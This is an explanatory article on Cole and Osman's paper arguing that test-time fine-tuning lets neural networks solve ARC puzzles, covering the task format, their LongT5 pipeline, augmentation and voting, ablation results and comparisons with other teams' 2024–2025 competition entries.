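# "Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater": Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman on deep learning for ARC

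## The ARC puzzles and how the paper came about

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a collection of visual puzzles that François Chollet, then an engineer at Google who had created the Keras deep learning library, published in 2019 as a test of machine intelligence. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data, did badly on ARC for years, and researchers doubted that it could ever do well. In *Don't Throw the Baby Out with the Bathwater*, Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman (2025) argued that a neural network can solve the puzzles if it keeps training during the test, briefly on each puzzle. Their team, MindsAI, had already got the highest score in the 2024 competition run by ARC Prize, the organisation that Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop set up around the puzzles.

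### How a task works

A single ARC puzzle is called a task. It starts with demonstration pairs, usually two to six, each showing an input grid and its correct output grid. The solver then gets a test input, sometimes more than one, and has to produce the output for each. Grids can be as large as 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. The task includes no instructions.

Cole and Osman illustrate the format with an easy task. Every red cell in the input acquires four yellow cells at its corners, every blue cell acquires four orange cells at its sides, and cyan and magenta cells stay as they are. Cut down to one small pair, with digits for the colours (0 black, 1 blue, 2 red, 4 yellow, 7 orange), it looks like this:

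```
input              output
0 0 0 0 0 0 0      4 0 4 0 0 7 0
0 2 0 0 0 1 0      0 2 0 0 7 1 7
0 0 0 0 0 0 0      4 0 4 0 0 7 0
```

Working this out is little help with the next task, which has a rule of its own.

The solver gets two attempts at each test input, and an attempt counts only if the whole grid is right, including its height and width. Even a program that got each cell right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, would get a full grid of 900 cells entirely right only about 41% of the time.

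Chollet built the test this way because he thought skill alone was poor evidence of intelligence. With enough training data, a developer can get a machine to play a game or label photographs very well, but the result mostly reflects the data. In 2019 he defined a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account its built-in knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of the generalisation. In *AI for science*, Mindfire adopted that definition for the ARC competitions it organised through Lab42, its laboratory in Davos. ARC is meant to limit the influence of built-in knowledge and experience. Every task has a new rule, so practice on old tasks should help little. The rules draw only on core knowledge, meaning basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry, which Chollet assumed any solver would already have.

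For that to work, some tasks have to stay secret. ARC has 400 public training tasks, which are the easiest, and 400 harder public evaluation tasks. Another 100 tasks are semi-private. ARC Prize does not publish them, but it uses them to score entries that call commercial models over the internet, so the companies running those models may have seen them. Scores on the last 100 tasks, the private evaluation set, determine the competition results, and entries run on these tasks without internet access.

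A score on one set of tasks does not reliably predict the score on another. In December 2024 ARC Prize (2024) listed a joint entry by the MARA(BARC) team and MIT that solved 62.8% of the public evaluation tasks and 47.5% of the semi-private ones. Comparing scores from different sets has misled people at least once. A week after the 2024 competition opened, Buck Shlegeris announced that his fellow AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had reached 51% with OpenAI's GPT-4o, apparently far above the previous best score. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*, pointed out that the 51% came from public tasks and the older record from private ones.

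### The early record of neural networks

Chollet ran the first ARC competition in 2020 on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests. According to the organisers' technical report, *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024), no deep learning entry scored above 1%. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, scored 0%. The leading entry, by Johan Sokrates Wind, who competed as Icecuber, solved 20% without a neural network. It was a brute-force search that applied small functions to pieces of the input grids and fed the results into further functions until some chain of them turned the demonstration inputs into the demonstration outputs.

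Wind's approach is induction, or program synthesis, in which the solver finds a program that reproduces the demonstration pairs and then runs it on the test input. The alternative is transduction, in which the solver predicts the output grid directly without writing down a rule. Language models such as GPT-3 usually attempted ARC by transduction. They did so as frozen models, meaning that their weights, the numbers that hold what a trained network has learned, did not change during use.

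The figure barely rose in four years, even though models grew much larger. GPT-4o scored 5% on the semi-private tasks in 2024. Other neural-network approaches in Cole and Osman's survey had only slightly more success. One group prompted GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 with whole tasks and reached 10.6% on the combined dataset. Another represented the grids as vectors, did arithmetic on them, and solved 2% of the public evaluation tasks. In 2022, a third group described ARC as impenetrable for the time being and built an easier substitute, with three objects per grid and a short list of transformations.

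The 20% that search scored proved less than it seemed to at the time. ARC Prize later found that 49 of the 100 private tasks had each been solved by at least one team in 2020, all by some variant of brute-force search. The organisers concluded that a large share of the original tasks gave little useful information about general intelligence. Search had done well partly because the puzzles suited it. The early networks did fail, but that was a failure of particular systems, most of which had no way to learn anything lasting from the task in front of them.

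That record no longer stands. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers and that had been trained on the public ARC tasks, scored 75.7% on the semi-private set within a computing budget of $10,000, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Chollet called it a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities" (quoted in Willison, 2024). ARC Prize has since released ARC-AGI-2 (2025), which *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) described as a more complex successor in the same format. It has also released ARC-AGI-3 (2026), a set of unfamiliar games in which a player has to explore and work out the goal (ARC Prize, 2026).

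### MindsAI's scores and its unpublished code

An early version of Cole and Osman's method won the 2023 ARCathon, the competition that Lab42 ran with Chollet. By the end of that year they had scored about 33% on the private set (Mitchell gives 34%). It was the best result at the time, and it came from a neural network. They described parts of the approach in a 2023 article for Lab42's website and in interviews, so the central idea, fine-tuning the network on each test task, was public early even though the details were not.

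ARC Prize launched its competition in June 2024, with more than a million dollars in prize money and a grand prize for any team that reached 85%. By then, Michael Hodel had joined Cole and Osman. Hodel had written RE-ARC, a program that generates fresh examples of the 400 training tasks. Cole and Osman report that adding its output to their training data improved performance further. Hodel is not an author of the paper but is credited in a footnote with a significant impact on the team's success in 2024.

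In July the three became the first to pass 40%, with a score of 41%, as ARC Prize's *Community Newsletter 3* announced. At that point only six teams had beaten the open-source templates that anyone could download and submit. MindsAI finished with 55.5%, and the ARChitects, who also used a language model, came next with 53.5%. A total of 1,430 teams took part.

Submissions closed on 10 November, and ARC Prize's *2024 Code Submissions Closed* (2024) gave teams until 24 November to publish their solutions, since only open-source entries could win prizes or appear on the final leaderboard. MindsAI did not publish its code, so the first prize of $25,000 went to the ARChitects instead. Osman later said in a podcast interview that the sum was too small to justify sharing the full pipeline. ARC Prize conceded that its incentives for open-sourcing were "not quite compatible" with well-funded research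 startups, and named MindsAI as the example.

This affected more than the prize. Kaggle ran the entry on hidden tasks, so there is little reason to doubt the score. But outsiders could not rerun the system or remove one part at a time to see which parts earned the points, so competitors had to reconstruct it. Guillermo Barbadillo, who came second among the prize-winners with 40%, wrote in his *Solution Summary* that the interviews contained little information, but enough for educated guesses that let him replicate MindsAI's results. Much of the independent evidence about the method therefore comes from people who built their own versions of it.

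MindsAI did release its code a year later, in the 2025 competition, which used ARC-AGI-2. It took third place with 12.64%. ARC Prize also gave Cole and Osman's paper an honourable mention in that year's awards.

### The paper and its 58%

By the time the paper appeared, Tufa Labs, a research company in Zurich founded by Benjamin Crouzier, had acquired the team, MindsAI, and made it the core of its research group. The notes to the podcast interview with Osman, *Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), are dated 22 March and link to a draft of the paper on GitHub. Cole and Osman posted the paper to the preprint server arXiv on 17 June 2025 and a revised version on 31 October.

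In the abstract, Cole and Osman claim the best score on the private set, 58%. Chollet and colleagues, who ran the competition, reported 55.5%. Cole and Osman attribute the 58% to a 2024 version of their method with "more optimizations and extended ARC training", and refer the reader to the ARC Prize website as a whole. Neither they nor the organisers have published an explanation for the difference. One guess is that the 58% came from a run after the competition closed, since the 55.5% is the figure for the competition itself.

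The gap of 2.5 points is only two or three tasks on a set of 100. If one treats those 100 as a sample from all the tasks Chollet might have written, the standard error on a score in this range is about five points, twice the gap. ARC Prize also worries that some of the progress on the private set may be adaptation to those particular puzzles, because teams had submitted about 10,000 entries against the same tasks since 2020. The better figure to quote is 55.5%, because the organisers vouch for it, but nothing in the dispute over deep learning depends on which figure is right.

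A bigger difficulty is that the paper does not fully describe the system behind either number. The strongest configuration that Cole and Osman give a breakdown for scored 39%, and they describe only in general terms what they added to raise the score from there.

The October revision seems to have been partly a change of emphasis, as its abstract appears to rank perceptual reasoning above logical inference more explicitly than the June abstract did. Osman had already presented ARC tasks as problems of perception in the March interview. In the paper, he and Cole call them more "perceptual" and qualitative than quantitative, closer to recognising what is in a picture than to deriving a result. This description matters because neural networks are known to be good at perception.

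## The authors' case: keep training the network on each puzzle

Cole and Osman consider ARC a perceptual problem because a task could follow so many possible rules. A few basic notions, such as object, colour and direction, combine into an almost endless set of transformations, which Cole and Osman see no efficient way to search. (Wind's search solved a fifth of the private tasks, so the argument is stronger for the harder ones.) Vision and language, where deep learning does well, are just as open-ended, and in them, as in ARC, the correct interpretation of one part depends on the rest.

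Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, use "perception" more narrowly than Cole and Osman do, to mean recognising the objects in a picture. They asked vision-language models, which take images as well as text, to describe each image separately in words and then work out the rule from the descriptions. Scores rose on three sets of ARC-style puzzles. When they checked the models' reasoning by hand, they traced about 80% of the failures to errors of perception. Cole and Osman also use the word for working out which features of a grid matter, which Wang and colleagues would mostly count as reasoning, so the 80% figure supports only part of Cole and Osman's thesis.

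Hu, Cy and colleagues come closer to testing it in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025). They trained a small image-processing network on ARC data alone, and then briefly on each test task. Building in the two-dimensional layout of the grids and training on shifted and resized copies raised its accuracy on the public evaluation tasks from 26.8% to 54.5%. Methods from computer vision clearly suit the puzzles. Oddly, Cole and Osman's network doesn't have the two-dimensional layout built in, since it receives every grid as a line of digits.

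The rest of the thesis concerns what deep learning consists of. A network starts out with random weights. An optimizer, which is an algorithm such as AdamW or SGD, measures the network's error on training examples and nudges each weight in the direction that reduces it. Once training is over, developers normally keep the network and leave the optimizer behind. Cole and Osman argue that the abstractions come from the two working together, so a system that has to form new abstractions during a test should run both. In symbols, with θ for the weights, D for a task's demonstration pairs and x for the test input:

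```
frozen model:             answer = f(θ, D, x)

test-time fine-tuning:    θ' = optimizer(θ, D)
                          answer = f(θ', D, x)
```

A frozen model has to rely on in-context learning, which means picking up a rule from the examples in its prompt. Test-time fine-tuning (TTFT) uses the demonstration pairs twice, once to adjust the weights and once in the prompt. Most other researchers call it test-time training. In 2024 it was also called "active inference", according to the podcast site VoiceRank.

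### Framing and the thinnest line

A simple task illustrates why the weights might need to change. Each grid has several coloured lines, and the answer is the colour of the one line that crosses no other. In the first few examples, that line also happens to be the thinnest. A person could easily settle on thinness and stop paying attention to where the lines cross. When a later example contradicts the idea, measuring the lines again doesn't help, and the person has to look at all the grids afresh. Cole and Osman use the term "framing" for the initial choice of what to look for.

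A network can get stuck in much the same way. It processes the grids in layers, each working on the output of the one before. If the early layers keep the widths but lose the crossings, the later layers have little information from which to recover the crossings. Updating the weights changes how every layer processes the grids, including the first.

This works only if training exposes the mistake. Suppose the network picks the thinnest line when it should pick the one that crosses no other. If the thinnest line does cross another in one of the demonstration pairs, the network gives the wrong colour, and the optimizer can reduce that error. But if the line that crosses no other is also the thinnest in every pair, training reinforces the wrong rule.

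Cole and Osman's evidence for framing is indirect. They cite research in which language models made better use of a long prompt when the question came at both ends, and they point to instruction tuning, which trains a model to give helpful answers instead of merely continuing a text. They report no measurement of whether TTFT replaces one framing with another inside their network. They also argue, more modestly, that a network may have the right rule and still get a cell or two wrong, and that practice on the task can make its output exact. One wrong cell fails the whole attempt, so TTFT could raise scores a good deal without any reframing.

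### From grid to text and back

*LongT5* (Guo, Ainslie and colleagues, 2021) extended Google's T5 language model to long documents. Cole and Osman chose it because ARC tasks can be long too. A task with three demonstration pairs and one test input has seven grids, with up to 6,300 cells in total. They mostly used the base version, which has about 220 million weights and is small for a language model. Its encoder processes the whole input, and its decoder then writes the output one token (a short piece of text) at a time.

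The network gets the entire task as one line of text. MindsAI's *arc-codet5-small*, the description of a model that the team released for the 2025 competition, gives the format in full. Here is an invented task in that format, with one demonstration pair and 2-by-2 grids, where the rule is to swap left and right:

```
solve: train input1 10 20 output1 5 2 2 012 01 02. test tinput1 30 03 toutput1
```

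Each row becomes a string of digits, with a space between rows. A short header before each output grid gives its length in characters, its height and width, and its colours in order of appearance. The correct answer is `5 2 2 03 03 30.`, where the 5 includes the space between rows. The network therefore has to output the grid's size before its first cell.

Some earlier methods for learning from a few examples convert each pair into a vector separately and then average the vectors. Cole and Osman say this would go wrong on a task where red objects flip horizontally and blue ones flip vertically. If one pair has only red objects and another only blue, a solver has to combine the two rules to handle a test input with both colours, and averaging may blur them. When the whole task is in one sequence, the network can relate any part of one pair to any part of another.

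How well it can do so depends on attention, the mechanism by which a network adjusts its representation of one token in light of others. Most language models mask their attention so that each token can draw only on earlier ones. A masked network therefore processes the first input grid without any information about the first output grid, so it has no sign of which features will matter. LongT5's encoder has no mask. According to VoiceRank, Osman made a related argument in a 2025 interview, saying that vision-language models suit ARC badly because their frozen image encoder fixes its representation of the picture before the question arrives.

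Cole and Osman overstate slightly when they write that each token can attend to the entire input at once. To save computation, Guo and colleagues limited each token to 127 neighbours on either side, which is about four rows of a 30-wide grid if every cell takes one token. In one of their two versions, a token can also attend to summaries of 16-token blocks from the rest of the input. In the other, information from farther away must pass through several layers. Cole and Osman do not specify which version they used.

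The decoder writes the output grid directly, rather than a program that would produce it. A program has one big advantage: the solver can check it by running it on the demonstration pairs. But it has to be free of syntax errors, spell out every step and work on any input the rule covers. Cole and Osman say that a person would usually solve the puzzle faster than they could write and debug code for it.

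### Training before the test

The team first trained LongT5 on a broad mixture of data, including question answering, short stories, mathematics, questions about images, and about 110,000 programming examples. Cole and Osman wanted variety because a network that has to handle many kinds of problem can rely less on memorised details and more on the prompt. They rate code especially highly because continuing a program from the middle requires keeping track of variables defined much earlier, whereas a reader can often continue a paragraph without having read its start.

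The ARC-like part of the mixture came largely from generators, programs that produce synthetic tasks. Some tasks involved repairing a damaged symmetrical pattern, and others were based on cellular automata, in which each cell changes according to its neighbours. One set used 100 different operations on strings of text instead of grids. For some tasks, the network had to predict both the output grid and the names of the functions that had generated it, so programs were part of training even though the final system outputs grids. Cole and Osman hold that so much ARC-like practice teaches general habits, such as checking a rule against every pair, though sceptics see it as memorization.

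Cole and Osman deliberately put more information into the generated tasks than a solver should need. Suppose the rule is to swap left and right, but every demonstration grid looks the same when flipped top to bottom. A half-turn would then produce the same outputs. If the test input lacks that symmetry, the task doesn't contain enough information to determine which rule is right, yet training still rewards the network for only one of the two answers. After many such tasks, the weights would favour mirroring regardless of the examples. Adding a demonstration pair without the symmetry removes the ambiguity, so the network can infer the rule from the prompt. Cole and Osman accept that human-made ARC tasks are sometimes ambiguous too, and that a bias towards the simpler rule is useful there, so they also want training to instil a preference for simple transformations.

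### Test-time fine-tuning on three demonstration pairs

When a test task arrives, the system has no answer for the test input, but it does have answers for the demonstration pairs. It therefore turns those pairs into practice tasks. With three pairs, A, B and C, it can hold out each one in turn:

| Pairs left as demonstrations | Practice question | Known answer |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | Input of A | Output of A |
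| A and C | Input of B | Output of B |
| A and B | Input of C | Output of C |

A square has eight symmetries: four rotations, counting the one that leaves it unchanged, and four reflections. Applying each symmetry to all the grids in the three practice tasks gives 3 × 8 = 24 versions. The two remaining demonstration pairs in each task can come in either order, which doubles the total to 48. In general, n pairs give 8 × n! practice tasks, so a task with two pairs has only 16 and one with four has 192. Shuffling the colours adds far more, because ten colours have about 3.6 million orderings. All the versions generated from a three-pair task still derive from the same three pairs.

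These changes often alter the rule. If objects fall to the bottom of the grid in the original, a quarter-turn makes them fall sideways. A colour shuffle might turn "red cells get yellow corners" into "green cells get blue corners". Each practice task is still consistent within itself, but directions and colours vary between tasks, so the network has to take them from the pairs in the prompt rather than store "down" or "yellow" in its weights.

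For each practice task, the network produces a probability p for every token of the known answer. The loss is the sum of −log p over those tokens, so it is large when the network gave the right tokens low probabilities. The optimizer then changes each weight w to w − η × (∂loss/∂w), where η is a small step size (AdamW uses a more elaborate version of this step). After a brief round of practice, the network gets the real task, with A, B and C all in the prompt, and answers its test input. Cole and Osman had two hours on a single graphics processor for the 100 private tasks, an average of 72 seconds per task for both practice and answer. They do not give the number of steps or the step size.

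Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, used nearly the same procedure with Meta's Llama models and tested parts of it that Cole and Osman did not test separately. On 80 of the public evaluation tasks, they solved 16 fewer without the transformations, a drop of 55%. When they trained on each pair with no other pairs in the prompt, they solved 11 fewer, a drop of 38%. Much of the benefit therefore depends on how the training examples are constructed.

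Cole and Osman update every weight in the network. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common alternative that requires less computation, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. They chose full updates for simplicity and reliability. They reason that ordinary training is known to be powerful enough to create new abstractions, and that ARC may require quite different ones from task to task. They concede that lighter methods may also work.

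### Beam search and voting

The decoder writes a grid one token at a time, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Suppose the correct color for a cell is red, but the decoder gives black a probability of 55% and red 45%. A greedy decoder takes black. But the best way to finish the grid has a probability of 50% after black and 90% after red, so the complete grid scores 0.55 × 0.50 = 0.275 with black and 0.45 × 0.90 = 0.405 with red. Beam search keeps several unfinished grids, so it can still end up with red. Cole and Osman expect this to work well on ARC because each task has exactly one correct answer and wrong beginnings tend to lose probability as the grid goes on, though they admit that a network is sometimes confidently wrong.

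The last step is AIRV, which stands for Augment, Inference, Reverse-augmentation and Vote. The system rotates or reflects the whole task, gets an answer, undoes the transformation on that answer, and repeats this for other orientations. It then submits the commonest grids. Here are two invented counts with eight orientations and one answer from each:

| Grid after reversal | Votes when errors scatter | Votes when errors agree |
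|---|---|---|
| Correct grid | 3 | 1 |
| Wrong grid P | 2 | 4 |
| Wrong grid Q | 1 | 3 |
| Wrong grid R | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong grid S | 1 | 0 |

In the middle column, the network is wrong in five of the eight orientations, but the correct grid still wins because correct answers always match, while there are many possible wrong answers and they usually differ. If each orientation independently gave the right grid 30% of the time, and no two wrong grids ever matched, at least two orientations would agree on the right grid about 74% of the time. The actual gain is smaller because all the answers come from the same weights, so the errors overlap.

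In the right-hand column the correct grid comes third, so it is not one of the two attempts. If only one wrong grid had received more votes, the correct grid would have been the second attempt. A wrong framing can leave the correct grid with no votes at all. Rotating a grid does not change which line is thinnest, so a network that relies on thinness gives the same wrong colour in all eight orientations. Only a change to the network itself, which TTFT might bring, can help in that case.

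Other teams' results suggest that wrong answers on ARC differ from one another more often than they agree. Hu and colleagues took a majority vote over 510 shifted and resized views of each test input, which raised their accuracy with one attempt from 35.9% to 49.8%. Akyürek and colleagues voted in two rounds, first within each type of transformation and then across types. Their score came close to what they would have achieved by always picking the correct grid when it was among the candidates. Most of their system's failures therefore happened because the correct grid was not among the candidates, rather than because a wrong grid outvoted it.

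### Design claims without figures

Cole and Osman give scores for TTFT, for AIRV, and for different model sizes and amounts of training. Their AIRV runs also used beam search, so the scores do not separate the two. For the following choices they report an observation or an argument, but no figures:

| Choice | What Cole and Osman report |
|---|---|
| Training on code | A larger gain than from adding language tasks |
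| Adding language and reasoning tasks | A gain on ARC |
| Predicting function names as well as grids | More robust than either alone |
| Overspecifying the generated tasks | Ambiguous tasks can lead to unwanted biases |
| Encoder-decoder over decoder-only | Substantially better at similar size |
| Answering with grids over writing code | Code did worse in initial trials |
| Updating all weights | No comparison with lighter methods |

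The encoder-decoder result matters most for Cole and Osman's argument, but they say they could not establish whether the missing mask or the two-part design was responsible. They think it was the mask. Some indirect evidence supports them. According to MindsAI's *arc-codet5-660m*, which also gives no figures, the team found while preparing a larger model for 2025 that removing encoder layers made training less efficient, whereas longer training could make up for cutting the decoder from 24 layers to 16. ARC Prize reported that the ARChitects improved substantially on their 2024 system in 2025 by switching to a model that does not write strictly from left to right, though they changed other things as well. On the other hand, Akyürek and colleagues solved about half of the public evaluation tasks using decoder-only Llama models with test-time training.

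The preference for grids over code may reflect the network's size, since writing a correct program is hard for a network with only 220 million weights. Akyürek and colleagues did best by using both. Their grid-predicting network reached 53.0% alone, and their joint entry with the MARA(BARC) team, which added a system that writes programs, reached 62.8%.

Later work differs on whether to update all of a network's weights. McGovern (2025), in *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models*, updated every weight of a very small network, while *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a modified LongT5 that adapts to each task through LoRA. Akyürek and colleagues also used LoRA, so test-time training can work well without updating most of the weights.

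## How much test-time fine-tuning adds

Cole and Osman tested their method on the 100 private tasks, with two attempts per task and two hours on a single P100 graphics processor. They compared three ways of using the trained network. It could answer directly, it could stay frozen and answer with AIRV, or it could go through TTFT first and then answer with AIRV. Three sizes of LongT5 solved these percentages of the tasks:

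| Network | Share of training data | Direct answer | AIRV only | TTFT and AIRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | All | 5 | 13 | 39 |
| Small | About 10% | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| Large | About 10% | 10 | 18 | 26 |

In the abstract, Cole and Osman report gains of "up to 260%" for AIRV and "a further 300%" for TTFT. These figures are the new scores as percentages of the old ones. AIRV raised the score from 5 to 13, an increase of 160%, and TTFT raised it from 13 to 39, an increase of 200%. Points are easier to compare here because a ratio depends so much on the starting score. AIRV added eight points for both the base and the large network, but this multiplied one score by 2.6 and the other by 1.8.

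With 100 tasks, a score of 39 has a standard error of about five points. The jump from 13 to 39 is still much too big to be luck, since the standard error of the difference is about six points and the jump is 26. The large network's gain from TTFT is less certain: eight points, again with a standard error of about six. (This treats the two runs as if they used different tasks. They used the same ones, which usually makes a comparison sharper, but Cole and Osman give only totals, so nobody else can work out by how much.)

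No condition uses TTFT without AIRV, so the 26 points measure what TTFT adds to a system that already uses AIRV. It might add more or less to one that doesn't. The eight points from AIRV include whatever beam search contributed. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* tested a similar network and found that switching from beam search to greedy decoding lowered the score by about three points.

### Network size and training data

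The rows of the table are harder to compare because the team lacked the computing power to train the small and large networks fully, and did not test a base network with 10% of the data or a large one with all of it. Any difference between rows could come from size, training, or both.

Cole and Osman draw two conclusions anyway. One is that size helps a frozen network more than extra ARC training does, because the large network beat the base network 10 to 5 and 18 to 13 with a tenth of the data. Each lead is five tasks. Even if the large network solved every task the base network did plus five more, two equally good networks would produce a split that lopsided about 6% of the time. Akyürek and colleagues provide better evidence on size, since they fine-tuned Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights on synthetic tasks before testing them. The frozen models improved with size, but after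 test-time training the two smaller ones performed equally well.

Cole and Osman also conclude that TTFT works better after a lot of ARC training, because the base network gained 26 points from TTFT and the large one only eight. But the large network may have gained less because it gets through fewer practice steps in two hours. They reply that the small network, which is faster, gained only seven points. This is a fair reply but not conclusive, since the small network may have gained little because it was too weak, and the large one because it was too slow.

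Cole and Osman propose "sedimentation" as the mechanism. Other researchers have found that during long training, complex features can move into a network's earlier layers. Cole and Osman suggest that if basic ARC concepts settle there, the rest of the network has more room for what is specific to the test task. They did not look inside their own network to check.

In *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026) varied pre-training and test-time training separately to isolate the effect of each. They tested two small networks, VARC (18 million weights) and TRM (7 million), on the 400 public evaluation tasks, using every combination of five amounts of pre-training and four test-time settings. Giving the networks about twenty times as many training examples at test time raised the score in all 20 comparisons, by a median of 6.1 points for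 VARC and 5.4 for TRM.

Pre-training usually raised the final score too, as Cole and Osman would expect. But without pre-training, the extra test-time training added between 8 and 19 points, more than the median. The two kinds of training seem to have partly replaced each other in these networks, whereas on Cole and Osman's account pre-training makes test-time training more valuable. The result may not carry over to a language model with 220 million weights, and each combination was run only once. The study also had no fully frozen condition, so it measures the effect of adding more test-time training, not the effect of having some rather than none.

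### From 39% to 58%

Cole and Osman did not separately test the optimizations and extra training that raised the score from 39% to 58%. That 19-point gain is more than twice what AIRV added to the base network. With the organisers' figure of 55.5% instead of 58%, the gain is still 16.5 points.

Hodel's RE-ARC examples, which the team added in early 2024, probably account for some of the difference. More computing time may also have helped. Chollet and colleagues give the limit in the 2024 competition as 12 hours on a P100, or about seven minutes per task. That is six times what Cole and Osman report for their experiment, which allowed 72 seconds per task. The results for VARC and TRM suggest that more practice on each task could plausibly add several points, though probably not 19.

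The paper doesn't give the date of the 39% run. The score falls between the team's 33% at the end of 2023 and its 41% in July 2024, so my tentative guess is that the run used an early 2024 version.

The 58% can't all be credited to TTFT, because extra training can improve a frozen network too, and the team has not published a score for its final system without TTFT.

### Comparisons by other teams

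Other researchers have since run their own comparisons with and without test-time training:

| Comparison | Tasks | Without | With | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cole and Osman, base network | 100 private | 13% | 39% | None reported |
| Akyürek and colleagues, 1 billion weights | 80 public | 5% | 29% | None reported |
| Akyürek and colleagues, 8 billion weights | 400 public | 18.3% | 47.1% | Voting added |
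| *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* | 177 written by the team | 13.6% | 46.1% | None |

The often-quoted "sixfold" gain comes from the second row. Its percentages look odd, because Akyürek and colleagues equate a loss of 16 tasks with a 55% drop, which works only if the full method solved 29 of the 80 tasks, or 36%. The 5 may also be a count. The ratio is about six either way, but it starts from a very low base, and they had also tuned some settings on those 80 tasks. On the full public set, the gain was 2.6-fold, including any contribution from voting.

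The last row is the cleanest test. The team used a modified LongT5 with about 200 million weights, close to Cole and Osman's base network, and switched off one component at a time, with five runs per setting. Removing test-time training lowered the score by 32.5 points, far more than any other change. Removing hand-written filters that rejected grids with implausible sizes or colours lowered it by 14 points.

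The system's candidates included the correct grid for 69% of the tasks with test-time training, but only 30% without it. So the frozen network would have scored lower even if it had always picked the right candidate. It had only about half as much computing time, and might have found a few more correct grids with the full amount. The team also wrote the 177 tasks and used them to choose settings, so the exact scores may be too high, but the gap is too large for this to explain much of it.

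In 2024, Chollet and colleagues made the stronger claim that no "static inference" system predicting grids directly had scored above 11%. Cole and Osman's frozen networks reached 13% and 18% with AIRV. The claim holds only if AIRV, which transforms a task and votes on the resulting predictions, doesn't count as static inference.

### What the network learns from the pairs

A higher score after test-time training does not prove that the network has learned the rule of the task, because it might only have adapted to the kind of task in the test. Akyürek and colleagues normally trained a separate set of LoRA weights for each task. When they trained one shared set on all the tasks together, the model solved seven fewer tasks, a drop of 24%. Separate training helped, but much of the gain remained without it. This doesn't show that adapting to the kind of task is enough, because the shared weights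 were still trained on each task's own pairs along with the other tasks' pairs.

To make the model more familiar with each test task, the LongT5 team looked up similar tasks and included them in the test-time fine-tuning. Across a dozen versions, the change in score ranged from −2.7 to +0.9 points.

The correct answers in the demonstration pairs seem to matter. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) reports an experiment on ARC-AGI-1 that used the same kind of per-task training but replaced the right outputs with wrong ones. Accuracy fell to 2%, and the benefit of the training disappeared. This rules out the idea that a network gains just from practising on the input grids. The result doesn't rule out much else, since training on wrong answers may itself do harm.

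The benefit is also smaller outside ARC. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 mostly language-based reasoning tasks, Akyürek and colleagues raised average accuracy from 50.5% to 57.8%, but accuracy fell from 85.7% to 80.4% on the task of evaluating true-or-false expressions. They suggest that test-time training suits tasks with a consistent pattern the model can learn and helps less with step-by-step calculation, though they don't give a definite reason.

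### The 2024 competition entries

The other leading entries of 2024 are evidence that the method worked for other teams, but they don't isolate how much it added. The ARChitects scored 53.5% with an 8-billion-parameter language model. They trained it first on public ARC-like data and then on all 100 hidden tasks together. They chose between candidate grids by checking how probable each one remained when they rotated, reflected or otherwise transformed the task.

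To reconstruct MindsAI's method, Barbadillo fine-tuned a language model with half a billion weights separately on each hidden task and took a majority vote over 96 predictions. According to *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report*, the model alone scored 33%, about what MindsAI had at the end of 2023. Combining it with Wind's brute-force search raised his final score to 40%.

Akyürek and colleagues also used a combined system to score 47.5% on the semi-private tasks. They found that test-time training let the grid-predicting network solve more of the tasks that the program-writing system could solve. An earlier network had solved 42.2% of those tasks, and one with their version of test-time training solved 73.5%. Adding programs still helped because the network couldn't solve the other 26.5%.

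### Who was first

Cole and Osman claim to be the first to show that deep learning can work on ARC, and describe Akyürek and colleagues' work as a replication based on TTFT. The organisers, Chollet and colleagues, largely support the first claim. They write that MindsAI "pioneered test-time training for ARC-AGI, beginning in 2023", and that it inspired many teams to invent their own versions.

The general idea predates Cole and Osman's work. In 2020 Yu Sun and colleagues used test-time training to help an image classifier handle unfamiliar kinds of images, and related work on "local learning" goes back to 1992. Sun's team had no correct labels for the test images, so they trained the classifier on a task made from the images themselves. ARC tasks come with solved examples, and the new step was to turn those into practice tasks. Cole and Osman acknowledge that TTFT is a form of test-time training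 and cite Sun's paper, so their claim is best read as one about ARC.

"Replication" overstates what Akyürek and colleagues did. They used different models, different training data and LoRA, and they could not have rerun MindsAI's unpublished code. The later version of their paper cites Sun and colleagues but not Cole and Osman. They may well have known of the 2023 article or the interviews, but their paper doesn't show that they did. A separately built system is more useful than a copy for judging whether the method works.

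MindsAI seems to have lost some of the credit by keeping its code private. Later researchers often cite the paper by Akyürek and colleagues, which came out seven months before Cole and Osman's. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* credits Akyürek and colleagues with the per-task recipe, and *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) cites them for updating weights at test time. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* lists "a novel application" of test-time training to ARC among its contributions, more than two years after MindsAI began using the method.

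### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

ARC-AGI-2 was a setback for the method at first. The 2024 approaches scored in the low single digits on the new tasks, according to *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models*. By November 2025 the best private score was 24.03%, and the top three teams all used some form of test-time training or refinement:

| Team | Score | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| NVARC | 24.03% | The ARChitects' 2024 method with far more synthetic data |
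| The ARChitects | 16.53% | A new model that repeatedly revises its own grid |
| MindsAI | 12.64% | TTFT, voting and new pre-training techniques |

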